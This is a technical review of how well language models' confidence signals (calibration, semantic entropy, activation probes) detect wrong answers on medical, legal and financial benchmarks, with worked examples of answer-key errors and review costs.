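The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might rate themselves better. Boie, Reis and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026). They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. After each answer, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

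GPT-5 answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly and had the lowest ECE, at 0.060. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127.

A model can have a low ECE and an AUROC of 0.5, so these figures don't show whether the newer models can identify their own errors. Some of the ECE is also due to chance, because the team computed it within each specialty, and a model that is right 90% of the time will often get 87 or 93 questions right in a sample of 100.

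Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.10 without making any confident errors. It therefore doesn't follow that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it. The differences between specialties are still a good reason to check calibration in the specialty where a hospital plans to use a model.

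### Agreement between samples

An answer letter is a single token, but a doctor who consults a model usually wants an explanation too. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties, had them write an explanation along with the letter, and computed the token signals over the whole written answer. Average token probability and the total log-probability of the answer both performed poorly at ranking and calibration, although total log-probability had given good results on questions outside medicine.

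This fits with the weaker results for perplexity in Bentegeac and colleagues' test. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so the few that decide between diagnoses have little effect on it. A hospital that wants to use token probabilities has to know which tokens determine the answer, which is easy when the prompt asks for an answer letter and much harder when the model responds in ordinary prose.

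The best signal in Testoni and Calixto's test was the semantic entropy of the chosen letters. They drew ten samples per question and shuffled the options each time, so that a model that tends to choose "A" wouldn't appear consistent. At a temperature of 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They note that earlier research on diagnosis and treatment questions also found that agreement between samples worked better than token probabilities or self-rated confidence.

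A model could have a good AUROC without being accurate. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 78% correctly. A weak model probably makes many errors by guessing, and guesses vary between samples, which makes them easy to detect. The small model would still save experts little work, because more than half of its answers would need correcting.

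The signal's quality also seemed to vary by specialty. Testoni and Calixto tested GPT-4.1 separately and found an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science. These differences are uncertain, however. For cardiology and gastroenterology, GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 90% of the 145 questions in each, so each AUROC depends on about 15 wrong answers. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 or more in either direction.

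#### Conformal sets and hesitation in the text

Testoni and Calixto also built conformal answer sets, meant to contain the right option 90% of the time. They set the cut-offs using 320 questions per specialty from a separate part of the same dataset. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets contained the right option 93.8% of the time, with an average of 1.18 options per set. Llama-3.1-70B's sets did so only 85.5% of the time and fell short of 90% in all six specialties tested. With 870 test questions, the overall shortfall is more than three times what sampling error would typically produce. This is most likely because the calibration questions weren't exchangeable with the test questions, even though both came from one dataset. The calibration and test data would differ much more if a hospital set its cut-offs on exam questions and then applied them to its patients.

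To avoid the compute needed to draw ten samples per question, Testoni and Calixto looked for a signal in the reasoning that two of the models write out. They counted the tokens, the self-directed questions and the occurrences of "Wait", then fitted a regression on 40% of the questions to predict whether the answer was right. On the remaining questions, the regression predicted correctness almost as well as semantic entropy. But the fitted weights differ between models. More occurrences of "Wait" pointed to a wrong answer in DeepSeek-R1-70B and to a right one in s1.1-32B. The method requires no access to a model's probabilities or activations, but a developer would need labelled answers from each new model to fit the weights.

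#### Mistakes in the answer key

Speech and language pathology stands out in this benchmark because every model scored between 27% and 35%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4.1 beat Llama-3.2-3B by only 3 percentage points, compared with 27 in clinical psychology. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the subject is unusually hard for language models, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. The calibration results also look wrong, because GPT-4.1's combined calibration score of 0.016 (where zero is perfect) is too low for a model that gets 69% of the questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.50.

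Mistakes in a key make a signal look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives 90 answers in 1,000 that disagree with the key, but on 20 of those questions the key is wrong and the model is right. If the signal ranks the 70 real errors with an AUROC of 0.90 and treats the other 20 like any right answer, the measured AUROC is

$$\frac{70 \times 0.90 + 20 \times 0.50}{90} \approx 0.81$$

The 20 correct answers would also be recorded as errors, many of them as confident errors. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but the mistakes in the answer key remain, so a growing share of the recorded errors are false. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous answers may have contributed to the poor results in social and preventive medicine. A specialist would have to read the disputed questions to find out, so even an exam with an answer key can end up needing expert labels.

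### Activations as a second source

A model's activations may contain information that its output doesn't show. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* describes PING, which trains small probes to choose the answer directly from the activations. On general and medical exam questions, PING matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' written answers and reduced ECE by up to 96%. When a model had been trained to withhold medical information, its written answers scored zero on MedMCQA, but the probe recovered 87% of the lost performance.

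That model's output probabilities would not have helped find the right answers, even though its activations still contained them. But the 96% is a best case, and a PING probe learns to answer exam questions, which is a different task from predicting whether an answer the model wrote is wrong.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) trained probes to recognise errors and then tried to correct the errors using the signals the probes detected. The main experiments sampled ten answers with written reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B for each US licensing question. Liu focused on "overthinking", defined as a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least six of its ten samples. These errors made up 31% of all wrong answers.

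A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Its balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was 62.3%. The signal is real but weak, since the probe detected only about a third of the overthinking cases.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes, to try to improve its answers. Liu tried 29 variants on Llama, each with a fixed direction, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In three variants that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but the changes did at least as much harm as good. One variant, which used the direction shared by all kinds of error, reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

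Liu's explanation is that the direction marking overthinking overlaps heavily with directions the model uses to work out its answer, so changing one disturbs the other. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations did somewhat better, gaining 2.8 points. A majority vote over ten samples gained 7.4 points, reaching 72.7% accuracy. With these methods, a warning from the activations is therefore more useful for withholding an answer than for correcting it, and someone still has to handle the withheld cases.

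To decide which answers to withhold, Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions but 0.610 on the test set, a drop Liu attributes mainly to a change in sampling temperature. The test score was still higher than those of five other uncertainty measures that need only one run, the best of which reached 0.569. Self-rated confidence reached 0.635, but asking for it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points. When the system released the 60% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct, 72.3% of them were correct.

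The same model had an AUROC of 0.73 for letter probability in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, where it answered without reasoning first. Written reasoning may explain the difference. Once a model's reasoning has led to option B, the model will give "B" a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. The two studies used different prompts and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Bentegeac and colleagues also expect reasoning models to make uncertainty harder to estimate. This matters because reasoning models now perform best on hard questions.

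### Questions about court cases

Legal databases can also supply known answers. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on US federal cases, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. The questions ranged from which court had decided a case to whether two decisions agreed. For the questions with reference answers, the researchers extracted a confidence score for each reply and compared these scores with how often the model was right.

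| Model | ECE on legal questions |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Calibration was worse on complex questions and on cases from lower courts. These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current systems.

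When asked which justice had written an opinion, Llama 2 gave Joseph Story's name far too often, and PaLM 2 gave John McLean's disproportionately often. A bias like this can produce the same wrong name in every sample, and output-level signals don't detect such errors.

To measure errors without an answer key, the researchers sampled two answers to questions such as a case's central holding and had GPT-4 check whether they contradicted each other, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. On central holdings, at least 63% of the queries produced a contradiction. The true error rate could be higher, because the method misses any mistake that a model makes twice. For instance, GPT-4 tended to reply that a dispute had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases go back to a lower court. For this reason, the researchers refused to treat agreement between samples as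 evidence that an answer was right.

The choice of questions can also make a model look better than it is. To test whether models knew which cases existed, the researchers asked only about real cases, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". In a separate experiment with invented cases, the models did tend to answer "yes" to everything. A confidence score that looked excellent on the first test would have failed on the second, which is the test that matters to a lawyer trying to catch invented citations.

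### From exams to patients and clients

Unlike a patient's case, an exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection to earlier tests of agreement between samples, which used question-answering tasks instead of health records. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: "next-word probability is not pre ...". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before ordering a test, and it depends on how common the disease is among similar patients. Testoni and Calixto note that the 2025 study covered only a few models that are now outdated.

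Models can be much less accurate on real patient records than on multiple-choice questions. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, models without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) diagnosed about 20% of cases correctly on MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B, had answered at least 82% of the questions correctly in ten of Testoni and Calixto's eleven specialties. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because choosing among four options is easier than naming a diagnosis from a record. But the models also did badly at recognising when a diagnosis was uncertain, with the best scoring only 5.7%. Fine-tuning raised the scores to between 59% and 66%.

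A drop in accuracy this large would make a threshold set on an exam unreliable. GPT-4o's cut-off released 79% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same on hospital records where the model was wrong 80% of the time, the system would release 158 right answers and 104 wrong ones out of every 1,000 it produced. About 40% of the released answers would then be wrong, compared with 2% on the exam.

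The two rates might well get worse too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement among each model's repeated answers to clinical problems that models often got wrong. OpenAI's o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models were the most accurate, but their answers still tended to agree far more often than they were right. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

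Doctors also have to keep several diagnoses in mind as new information arrives. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports on a test with 29 patient cases in which several models did well at naming the final diagnosis but poorly at building and maintaining a list of alternatives. The probability of an answer letter measures confidence in one choice at one moment, so it can't show that the model has dropped a dangerous alternative too early.

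A client's legal question may also rest on a mistake. *Large Legal Fictions* includes questions with false premises, such as one asking for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. Most of the models tended to accept the premise and supply a year. Llama 2 usually rejected it, but often by denying that a real case or justice existed. Every year is a wrong answer to this question, so a signal that helps a model choose between years can't protect the client. Before relying on such a signal, a law firm would have to test it on questions with no valid answer and check whether its warnings lead a lawyer to question the premise.

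## Detectors trained on model activations: financial and legal tasks

Financial analysts often need figures that a company's annual report gives only indirectly, such as the percentage change in revenue between two years. FinQA and TAT-QA are public datasets of questions about such figures, based on the tables and text of real filings. To answer a question, a model has to find the right numbers and calculate with them. A program can then check the result against an answer key.

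Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used both sets to test whether a probe can detect confident errors in finance. This study is separate from *Unanimously Wrong*, the medical study described earlier. Wang tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Wang prompted them to write out their reasoning, but did not test newer models' built-in reasoning mode.

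### How the financial probe works

Wang took the activation vectors from the layer two thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over all the tokens in each answer, which gave one vector of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per answer. Wang then trained a linear probe on these vectors to predict whether an answer was wrong. Averaging removes the need to identify which tokens decide the answer.

A second probe reads only the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It can estimate the risk of an error from the question and the filing, but it has no information about the answer.

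Wang chose in advance to probe at two-thirds of each model's depth, then trained probes at every layer to check the choice. Two-thirds depth was best for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was halfway up, but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher than at two-thirds depth.

A program graded the answers against the key, and Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of its grades are wrong. To measure confidence, Wang sampled eight answers to each question and counted an answer as confident if all eight agreed. Wang compared the probe with four output-level signals, including token log-probabilities and P(True), and with a classifier trained on all four together. The classifier learns from labelled answers, as the probe does, so if the probe beats it, the labels alone can't be the reason.

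### Confident errors in finance

On FinQA, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time on more than 80% of the questions, and about 23% of those unanimous answers were wrong. These unanimous errors made up 19% of its answers, compared with 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A bank that treated agreement as a sign of safety would release all of these errors.

The table shows how well each signal ranked the unanimous FinQA answers, measured by AUROC.

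| Model | Best single output-level signal | Four output-level signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probe over the answer scored 0.13 to 0.15 higher than the best single signal, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero for all three models. Wang computed the intervals by resampling whole filings, because several questions can depend on the same filing.

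Most of the lead was present before the model started writing its answer. Reading the answer added almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.04 for the other two models. Much of what the probe detects is therefore the risk that the model will get the question wrong, and a smaller part is evidence of a mistake in the answer it wrote.

The probe was less useful on answers where the eight samples disagreed. On FinQA, its lead over the best single signal fell to between 0.05 and 0.06, and on TAT-QA the combined output-level signals did better than the probe in all three models.

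The TAT-QA result for confident answers is uncertain too. The probe scored 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for the best single signal. But each model gave only 44 to 74 answers that were unanimous and wrong, and two of the three confidence intervals for the probe's lead include zero.

The probe was also not always the best signal over all answers. On FinQA, agreement between the eight samples had an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.76 for the probe. For Qwen3-8B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 and the probe 0.79. Llama-3.1-8B's answers vary when its uncertainty is high, so a firm that could afford eight extra answers per question might prefer to use agreement. The extra answers would be a poor use of money with Qwen3-8B because it repeats most of its errors.

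### What the probe may have learned

Models make more errors on questions that need several steps of arithmetic than on questions that need one. A probe could therefore predict errors better than chance by learning to recognise the multi-step questions, without detecting anything about the knowledge stored in the model.

Wang tested for this by training a probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can learn which words tend to accompany errors. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.625 on FinQA. With the trained models, the probe before the answer reached 0.68 to 0.72 over all FinQA answers, and the probe over the answer reached 0.76 to 0.79. AUROC margins don't add up exactly, but it looks as if the wording of the question and the filing could account for more than half of the before-answer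 probe's margin over 0.5 and a little under half of the over-answer probe's.

Another of Wang's results suggests that the wording of the answer also helps. Before any layer had processed the tokens, the averaged probe already scored between 0.67 and 0.70. At that point the vectors encode only which tokens the answer contains. A classifier that counted the words in the written answer could probably do about as well, without access to the model's activations.

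#### Types of error

Wang also sorted the wrong FinQA answers by type. For example, if a company's revenue fell from 200 million dollars in 2015 to 150 million in 2016, the correct answer for the change is −25%. A model that divides by the 2016 figure and gets −33% makes a computation error. Using the 2014 revenue is a selection error, answering +25% is a sign error, and answering −2.5% is a scale error.

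Computation errors made up 38% to 53% of the confident errors, selection errors 27% to 38%, and sign errors 11% or 12%. The probe had its largest advantage on computation and sign errors, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the combined output-level signals. It had a smaller advantage on selection errors and no consistent advantage on scale errors. Some of the confident errors were refusals, such as a reply that the filing doesn't give the figure, and every signal detected these well. Wang removed them to check whether they explained the probe's advantage, which changed by only about 0.01.

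#### Mistakes in the financial answer keys

The answer keys in financial datasets also contain mistakes. For *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025), eight graduate students and two chartered financial analysts rechecked several public datasets. In CodeFinQA, which is built from FinQA, they corrected 6.9% of the answers and reworded another 7.3% of the questions because they were ambiguous or impossible to solve. In CodeTAT-QA, the figures were 6.6% and 3.1%. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) describes a review of 100 errors that another system made on FinQA, 7% of which came from a faulty answer key or question.

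As in the medical tests, such cases can be mistaken for confident errors. If 7% of Qwen3-8B's errors were of this kind and the model's answers were unanimous on all of them, its rate of confident errors would fall from 19% to about 17%. If the key were wrong on 6.9% of all questions and the model unanimously gave the right answer to every one of them, the rate would fall to about 12%. Either way, most of the confident errors would remain.

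Rules about the form of an answer can matter even more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on CodeFinQA rose from 61% to 87% after Tang and colleagues revised 14% of the questions and specified the units, signs and decimal places. Since they revised so few questions, the clearer rules probably account for much of the rise.

A probe trained on an answer key learns to predict disagreement with that key, including disagreement over conventions. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* includes an error in which the model gave the signed difference between two values and the key gave the absolute difference. An analyst might accept either. If a key consistently uses one form, a probe can learn to flag the other, which would look like skill at finding sign errors.

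Learned conventions might also partly explain why the probes did not transfer between FinQA and TAT-QA, even though both datasets ask for calculations from company filings. When Wang trained a probe on one and tested it on the other, it lost between 0.07 and 0.16 AUROC and typically did worse than the output-level signals on the new dataset. Wang does not attribute the loss to any particular type of error, because TAT-QA lacks the worked solutions needed to sort errors by type.

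### Choosing which answers to review

Suppose a bank uses Qwen3-8B to answer 1,000 questions like those in FinQA, and its analysts have time to review 200 of the answers. About 301 of the 1,000 are wrong. The table compares the results of using different signals to choose the 200.

| How the bank chooses 200 answers | Errors caught | Errors among the 800 released | Error rate among the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
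| At random | 60 | 241 | 30% |
| P(True) | 111 | 190 | 24% |
| Four output-level signals combined | 114 | 187 | 23% |
| Probe over the answer | 135 | 166 | 21% |
| A perfect ranking | 200 | 101 | 13% |

The probe makes good use of the analysts' time, since about two thirds of the answers they read are wrong. However, 21% of the released answers are still wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 13%, because the model makes more errors than the analysts can read. With the probe's ranking, reviewing 300 answers would catch 58% of the errors and lower the error rate among the other 700 to about 18%.

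The probe catches 24 more of the 301 errors than P(True) does. The gain comes entirely from confident errors, meaning the roughly 190 that are unanimous. The probe finds 76 of these (40%), compared with 44 (23%) for P(True). It finds slightly fewer of the remaining errors than P(True) does.

The probe's benefit depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B, reviewing 20% of the answers caught 44% of the errors when the probe chose which to review, compared with 32% for P(True) and 38% for the combined signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and the combined signals both caught 38%. Wang also tried dividing the reviews between answers that looked uncertain and answers that the probe flagged, but this did not reliably improve on using the probe alone.

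#### Reviewers who make mistakes

These counts assume that reviewers never make mistakes and so catch every error that reaches them. In *FinQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, two finance professionals each answered 200 of the questions, and on average 91% of their answers matched the key. If the bank's analysts were equally accurate, about 18 of the 200 reviewed answers would still be wrong. The error rate among the unread answers would stay at 21%, but the number of errors in the whole batch would rise from 166 to about 184. The true increase could be smaller, since some of the professionals' recorded errors may be mistakes in the key.

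Cheaper reviewers wouldn't help. Crowd workers without financial training answered only 51% of the questions correctly, fewer than the 70% that Qwen3-8B gets right.

The professionals earned 2 dollars a question. At that price, releasing the 800 answers unread would be cheaper than reviewing them only if the average error cost the bank less than about 10 dollars (2 divided by 0.21). Reviews by a bank's own analysts would cost more than 2 dollars each, but a wrong figure in a credit decision would cost far more than 10. The probe is therefore useful for deciding what to read first when analysts can't read everything, but it doesn't make the remaining answers safe to release.

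Running the probe takes almost no compute, but the bank would have to host the model itself, because providers of closed models don't give customers access to activations.

### Reasoning models and detectors that read the text

Wang's results don't show whether probes work on models with a built-in reasoning mode, or whether a detector that reads only the written answer could do as well. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues examined both questions in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), using six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B.

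The team trained detectors on 10,000 questions from ten datasets, including TAT-QA and a set of law exams, then tested them on about 52,000 questions from six other datasets, including FinQA and LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-5-nano graded the free-text answers. Because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens per question, the team split the text into chunks wherever the model changed direction, for example to correct itself, and used activations from each chunk.

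The best detector based on activations had a mean AUROC of 0.659. A detector that read only the written reasoning reached 0.672, but the difference is well within the variation between models. A detector based on output probabilities reached 0.639, and self-rated confidence reached 0.603. More elaborate ways of combining the chunks hardly helped. A network that modelled the links between them scored 0.656, and a much simpler one that read them in order scored 0.653.

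These scores are lower than Wang's, as expected, since the detectors were tested on new datasets. They also give developers little reason to prefer activations to text for reasoning models. A text-based detector would have the practical advantage of working on closed models, as long as the provider shows the reasoning. But none of the detectors ranked errors well enough to be trusted to decide which financial or legal answers to release.

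### Detecting wrong predictions of court decisions

In law, past judgments can serve as the correct answers. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict how courts had ruled, then trained detectors to identify wrong predictions.

The experiments used two legal datasets. The first, ECHR, has 7,100 training cases and 2,998 test cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model has to predict whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The second, ILDC, has 5,082 training cases and 1,517 test cases from the Supreme Court of India, and the model has to predict whether the court accepted or rejected an appeal.

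Santra and colleagues call the Indian task bail decision prediction, but the dataset covers much more than bail. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, who built it (*ILDC for CJPE*, 2021), did not restrict it to any class of case. Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (*Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option*, 2024) describe two of the cases: an appeal against a conviction for stealing a gold chain and a dispute over an employee's discharge.

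The language model reads a case and writes a one-word prediction, such as "Accept" or "Reject". The system records the model's activations at the first token of that prediction, from either the middle or the last layers. The detector, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, uses these activations to classify the prediction as right or wrong. Santra and colleagues trained it on 60% of the training cases and used the rest to decide when to stop training and to test it. On the held-out training cases, most detectors had an AUROC above 0.85, and the best one for Llama-3.1-8B on Indian cases reached 0.95.

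The detectors were then used on the test cases in two ways. In the "refrain" setting, the system withholds every prediction the detector flags so a lawyer can decide the case. In the "reverse" setting, it replaces each flagged prediction with the opposite one.

On the Indian cases, Llama-3.1-8B alone was right 54.84% of the time, barely better than chance. Reversing the flagged predictions raised its accuracy to 74.85%. Withholding them instead raised accuracy to 84.52% on the cases it still answered, but those were only 43.44% of the total. The other 56.56% would go to a lawyer, although the model had predicted roughly a third of them correctly.

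The result also depends on which layers' activations the detector uses. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Indian cases in the reverse setting, one detector based on the last layers raised accuracy from 59% to 76%, but the corresponding detector based on the middle layers raised it by less than a percentage point.

The best Llama-3.1-8B detector also did worse on the test cases than its AUROC of 0.95 suggests. It flagged 85% of the wrong predictions but also 34% of the right ones. A yes/no flag with those rates has an AUROC of about 0.76. Turning a score into a flag loses some information, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The mix of outcomes may explain part of it. The court rejected 62% of the appeals in the training set, so a detector does better on held-out training cases if it rates "Reject" predictions as more likely to be right than "Accept" predictions. This doesn't help on the test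 set, where the outcomes are evenly balanced.

### The detector may have learned to predict outcomes

When there are only two possible answers, knowing the prediction and whether it is correct reveals the true outcome. Let $p$ be the model's prediction and $y$ the court's decision, each 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and let $c$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$y = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1-p & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

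If a model answered "Reject" for every case, its wrong predictions would be exactly the appeals that the court accepted, so a detector trained to find them would be learning to recognise successful appeals. The same holds for a model that gives both answers. The activations at the first token show which word the model is writing, so a detector that can predict the outcome of the case can also identify wrong predictions, without needing any sign that the model has made a mistake.

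In the reverse setting, the system is effectively a classifier of court decisions, trained on thousands of past judgments. Its accuracy should therefore be compared with that of an ordinary classifier trained on the same judgments, but Santra and colleagues compare their systems only with the language models by themselves.

Earlier papers on the two datasets allow a rough comparison. Malik and colleagues trained a classifier based on XLNet, an early language model, on the same 5,082 Indian training cases, and it was right on 75.06% of the same 1,517 test cases. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, did the same for the European cases with several classifiers. They report precision and recall averaged over the two outcomes, and the approximate accuracies in the table are calculated from those averages.

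| System | Accuracy on Indian cases | Accuracy on European cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common outcome | 50% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 55% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its best detector, reversing | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary classifier based on word and phrase counts | – | about 74% |
| Ordinary classifier based on an early language model | 75% | about 86% |

On the European cases, all three language models by themselves did worse than a system that always answers "violation". Adding the best detector brought Llama-3.1-8B to about the level of a 2019 classifier that counts words and phrases, but still well below the best classifier of that year. The whole improvement could therefore come from the detector learning to predict case outcomes from the labels.

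This doesn't prove that the activations contain no sign of error. Researchers could look for one by training a detector on cases from one court and testing it on cases from the other. Knowledge of which appeals succeed at the Supreme Court of India should be of little use in Strasbourg, but a general sign that the model has made a mistake might carry over. Researchers could also use questions with many possible answers, as Wang did. Marking −25% as wrong doesn't identify the right percentage, so Wang's probe couldn't have raised its score by working out the answers, as a detector for legal cases with two possible outcomes can. It may still have learned which questions are hard.

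The refrain setting has a similar problem, because an ordinary classifier can also abstain. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one on the same Indian cases, and it decided 67% of them with 87% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B with its detector decided 43% with 85% accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, since their system also used the citations between cases and a language model that Malik and colleagues had already trained on Indian judgments. Still, a law firm with thousands of labelled judgments would have good reason to try a classifier first.

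#### What the legal task measures

The Indian task is also easier than the one a lawyer faces before a hearing, because Malik and colleagues removed the part of each judgment that states the decision but left much of the court's reasoning. In the gold chain case, the remaining text includes the judges' remark that they find it difficult to uphold the lower courts' view of the appellant. Several of the study's classifiers worked best on the last 512 tokens of a document, where this kind of reasoning usually appears.

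Five legal experts (a law professor and students) read 56 of these documents and predicted the decision correctly 94% of the time on average, with individual scores from 89% to 98%. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on about 15% of the cases that its detector marked as safe to answer, while the experts were wrong on about 6% of all the cases they read. The expert sample is small, but the comparison doesn't support letting the system decide even the cases marked as safe. These figures are of little use to a client deciding whether to appeal, because the judges haven't yet written their reasoning.

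### Where the labels came from

Neither Wang nor Santra and colleagues had to pay an expert to judge the models' answers. In finance, a program compared each number with an answer key that finance professionals had helped to produce. The key costs at least 2 dollars a question to produce, but a developer can then use it to grade any number of models for almost nothing. An expert's judgement of one model's free-text answer is harder to reuse because the next model will word its answer differently.

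The legal labels took even less work to collect because the courts had already decided the cases. Malik and colleagues automatically extracted the decisions from the text of the judgments, and the European court's database records which articles a state violated.

But a judgment exists only for a dispute that a court has decided, and it records the result, which doesn't show whether a model's reasons were sound. Most questions clients ask lawyers, such as whether a clause in a draft contract is enforceable, never reach a court, so a law firm that wanted a detector for them would have to pay lawyers to label the answers. A bank whose analysts ask questions outside the public datasets would have to pay for its own answer key, and Wang's transfer results suggest it would need another for each new kind of question.

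## Free-text clinical answers and summaries

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is right or wrong as a whole, a paragraph of medical advice can be mostly right and still dangerous. Suppose a model tells a woman who is seven months pregnant to treat a headache with rest, water and ibuprofen. This is ordinary advice for a headache, but ibuprofen at that stage of pregnancy could harm the baby. A doctor would call the answer unsafe, even though a grader who counts correct claims would give it two out of three.

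*WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health topics and, as a doctor would, counted a response as harmful if it contained any unsafe statement or left out something the patient needs to stay safe. The share of harmful responses ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Omissions are especially hard to detect with internal signals, because a missing warning has no tokens to score.

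Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model might assign almost all its probability to answers that advise the woman against ibuprofen, but be equally likely to start with "Avoid" or "Don't". The first word then has a probability of about 0.5, although the advice is the same either way. Averaging over the whole answer doesn't help. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the name of the drug has a probability of 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.943. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* likewise criticizes scores for whole sentences and paragraphs because they can't identify which detail a model made up.

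### Semantic entropy on women's health questions

Semantic entropy is designed to measure how much repeated answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested it on more than 1,600 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions come from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. The team removed the answer options and had GPT-4o write ten short answers to each question, group them by meaning and grade them against the official answer.

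GPT-4o got half the questions right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. For answers longer than 60 characters, about the length of a short sentence, accuracy fell to 36% and semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.73.

Three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology then judged the answers to 105 of the questions. Measured against their judgements, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97, while that of perplexity was 0.57. The 0.97 depends heavily on which response is treated as the model's answer. The specialists judged both the most common meaning among the ten answers and the answer with the lowest perplexity.

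| Number of meanings GPT-4o found | Most common meaning judged right | Lowest-perplexity answer judged right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 6 to 8 | 0% | 33% to 50% |

The 0.97 is for the most common meaning. For the lowest-perplexity answer, ranking the questions by their number of meanings gives an AUROC of only about 0.6, calculated from these percentages.

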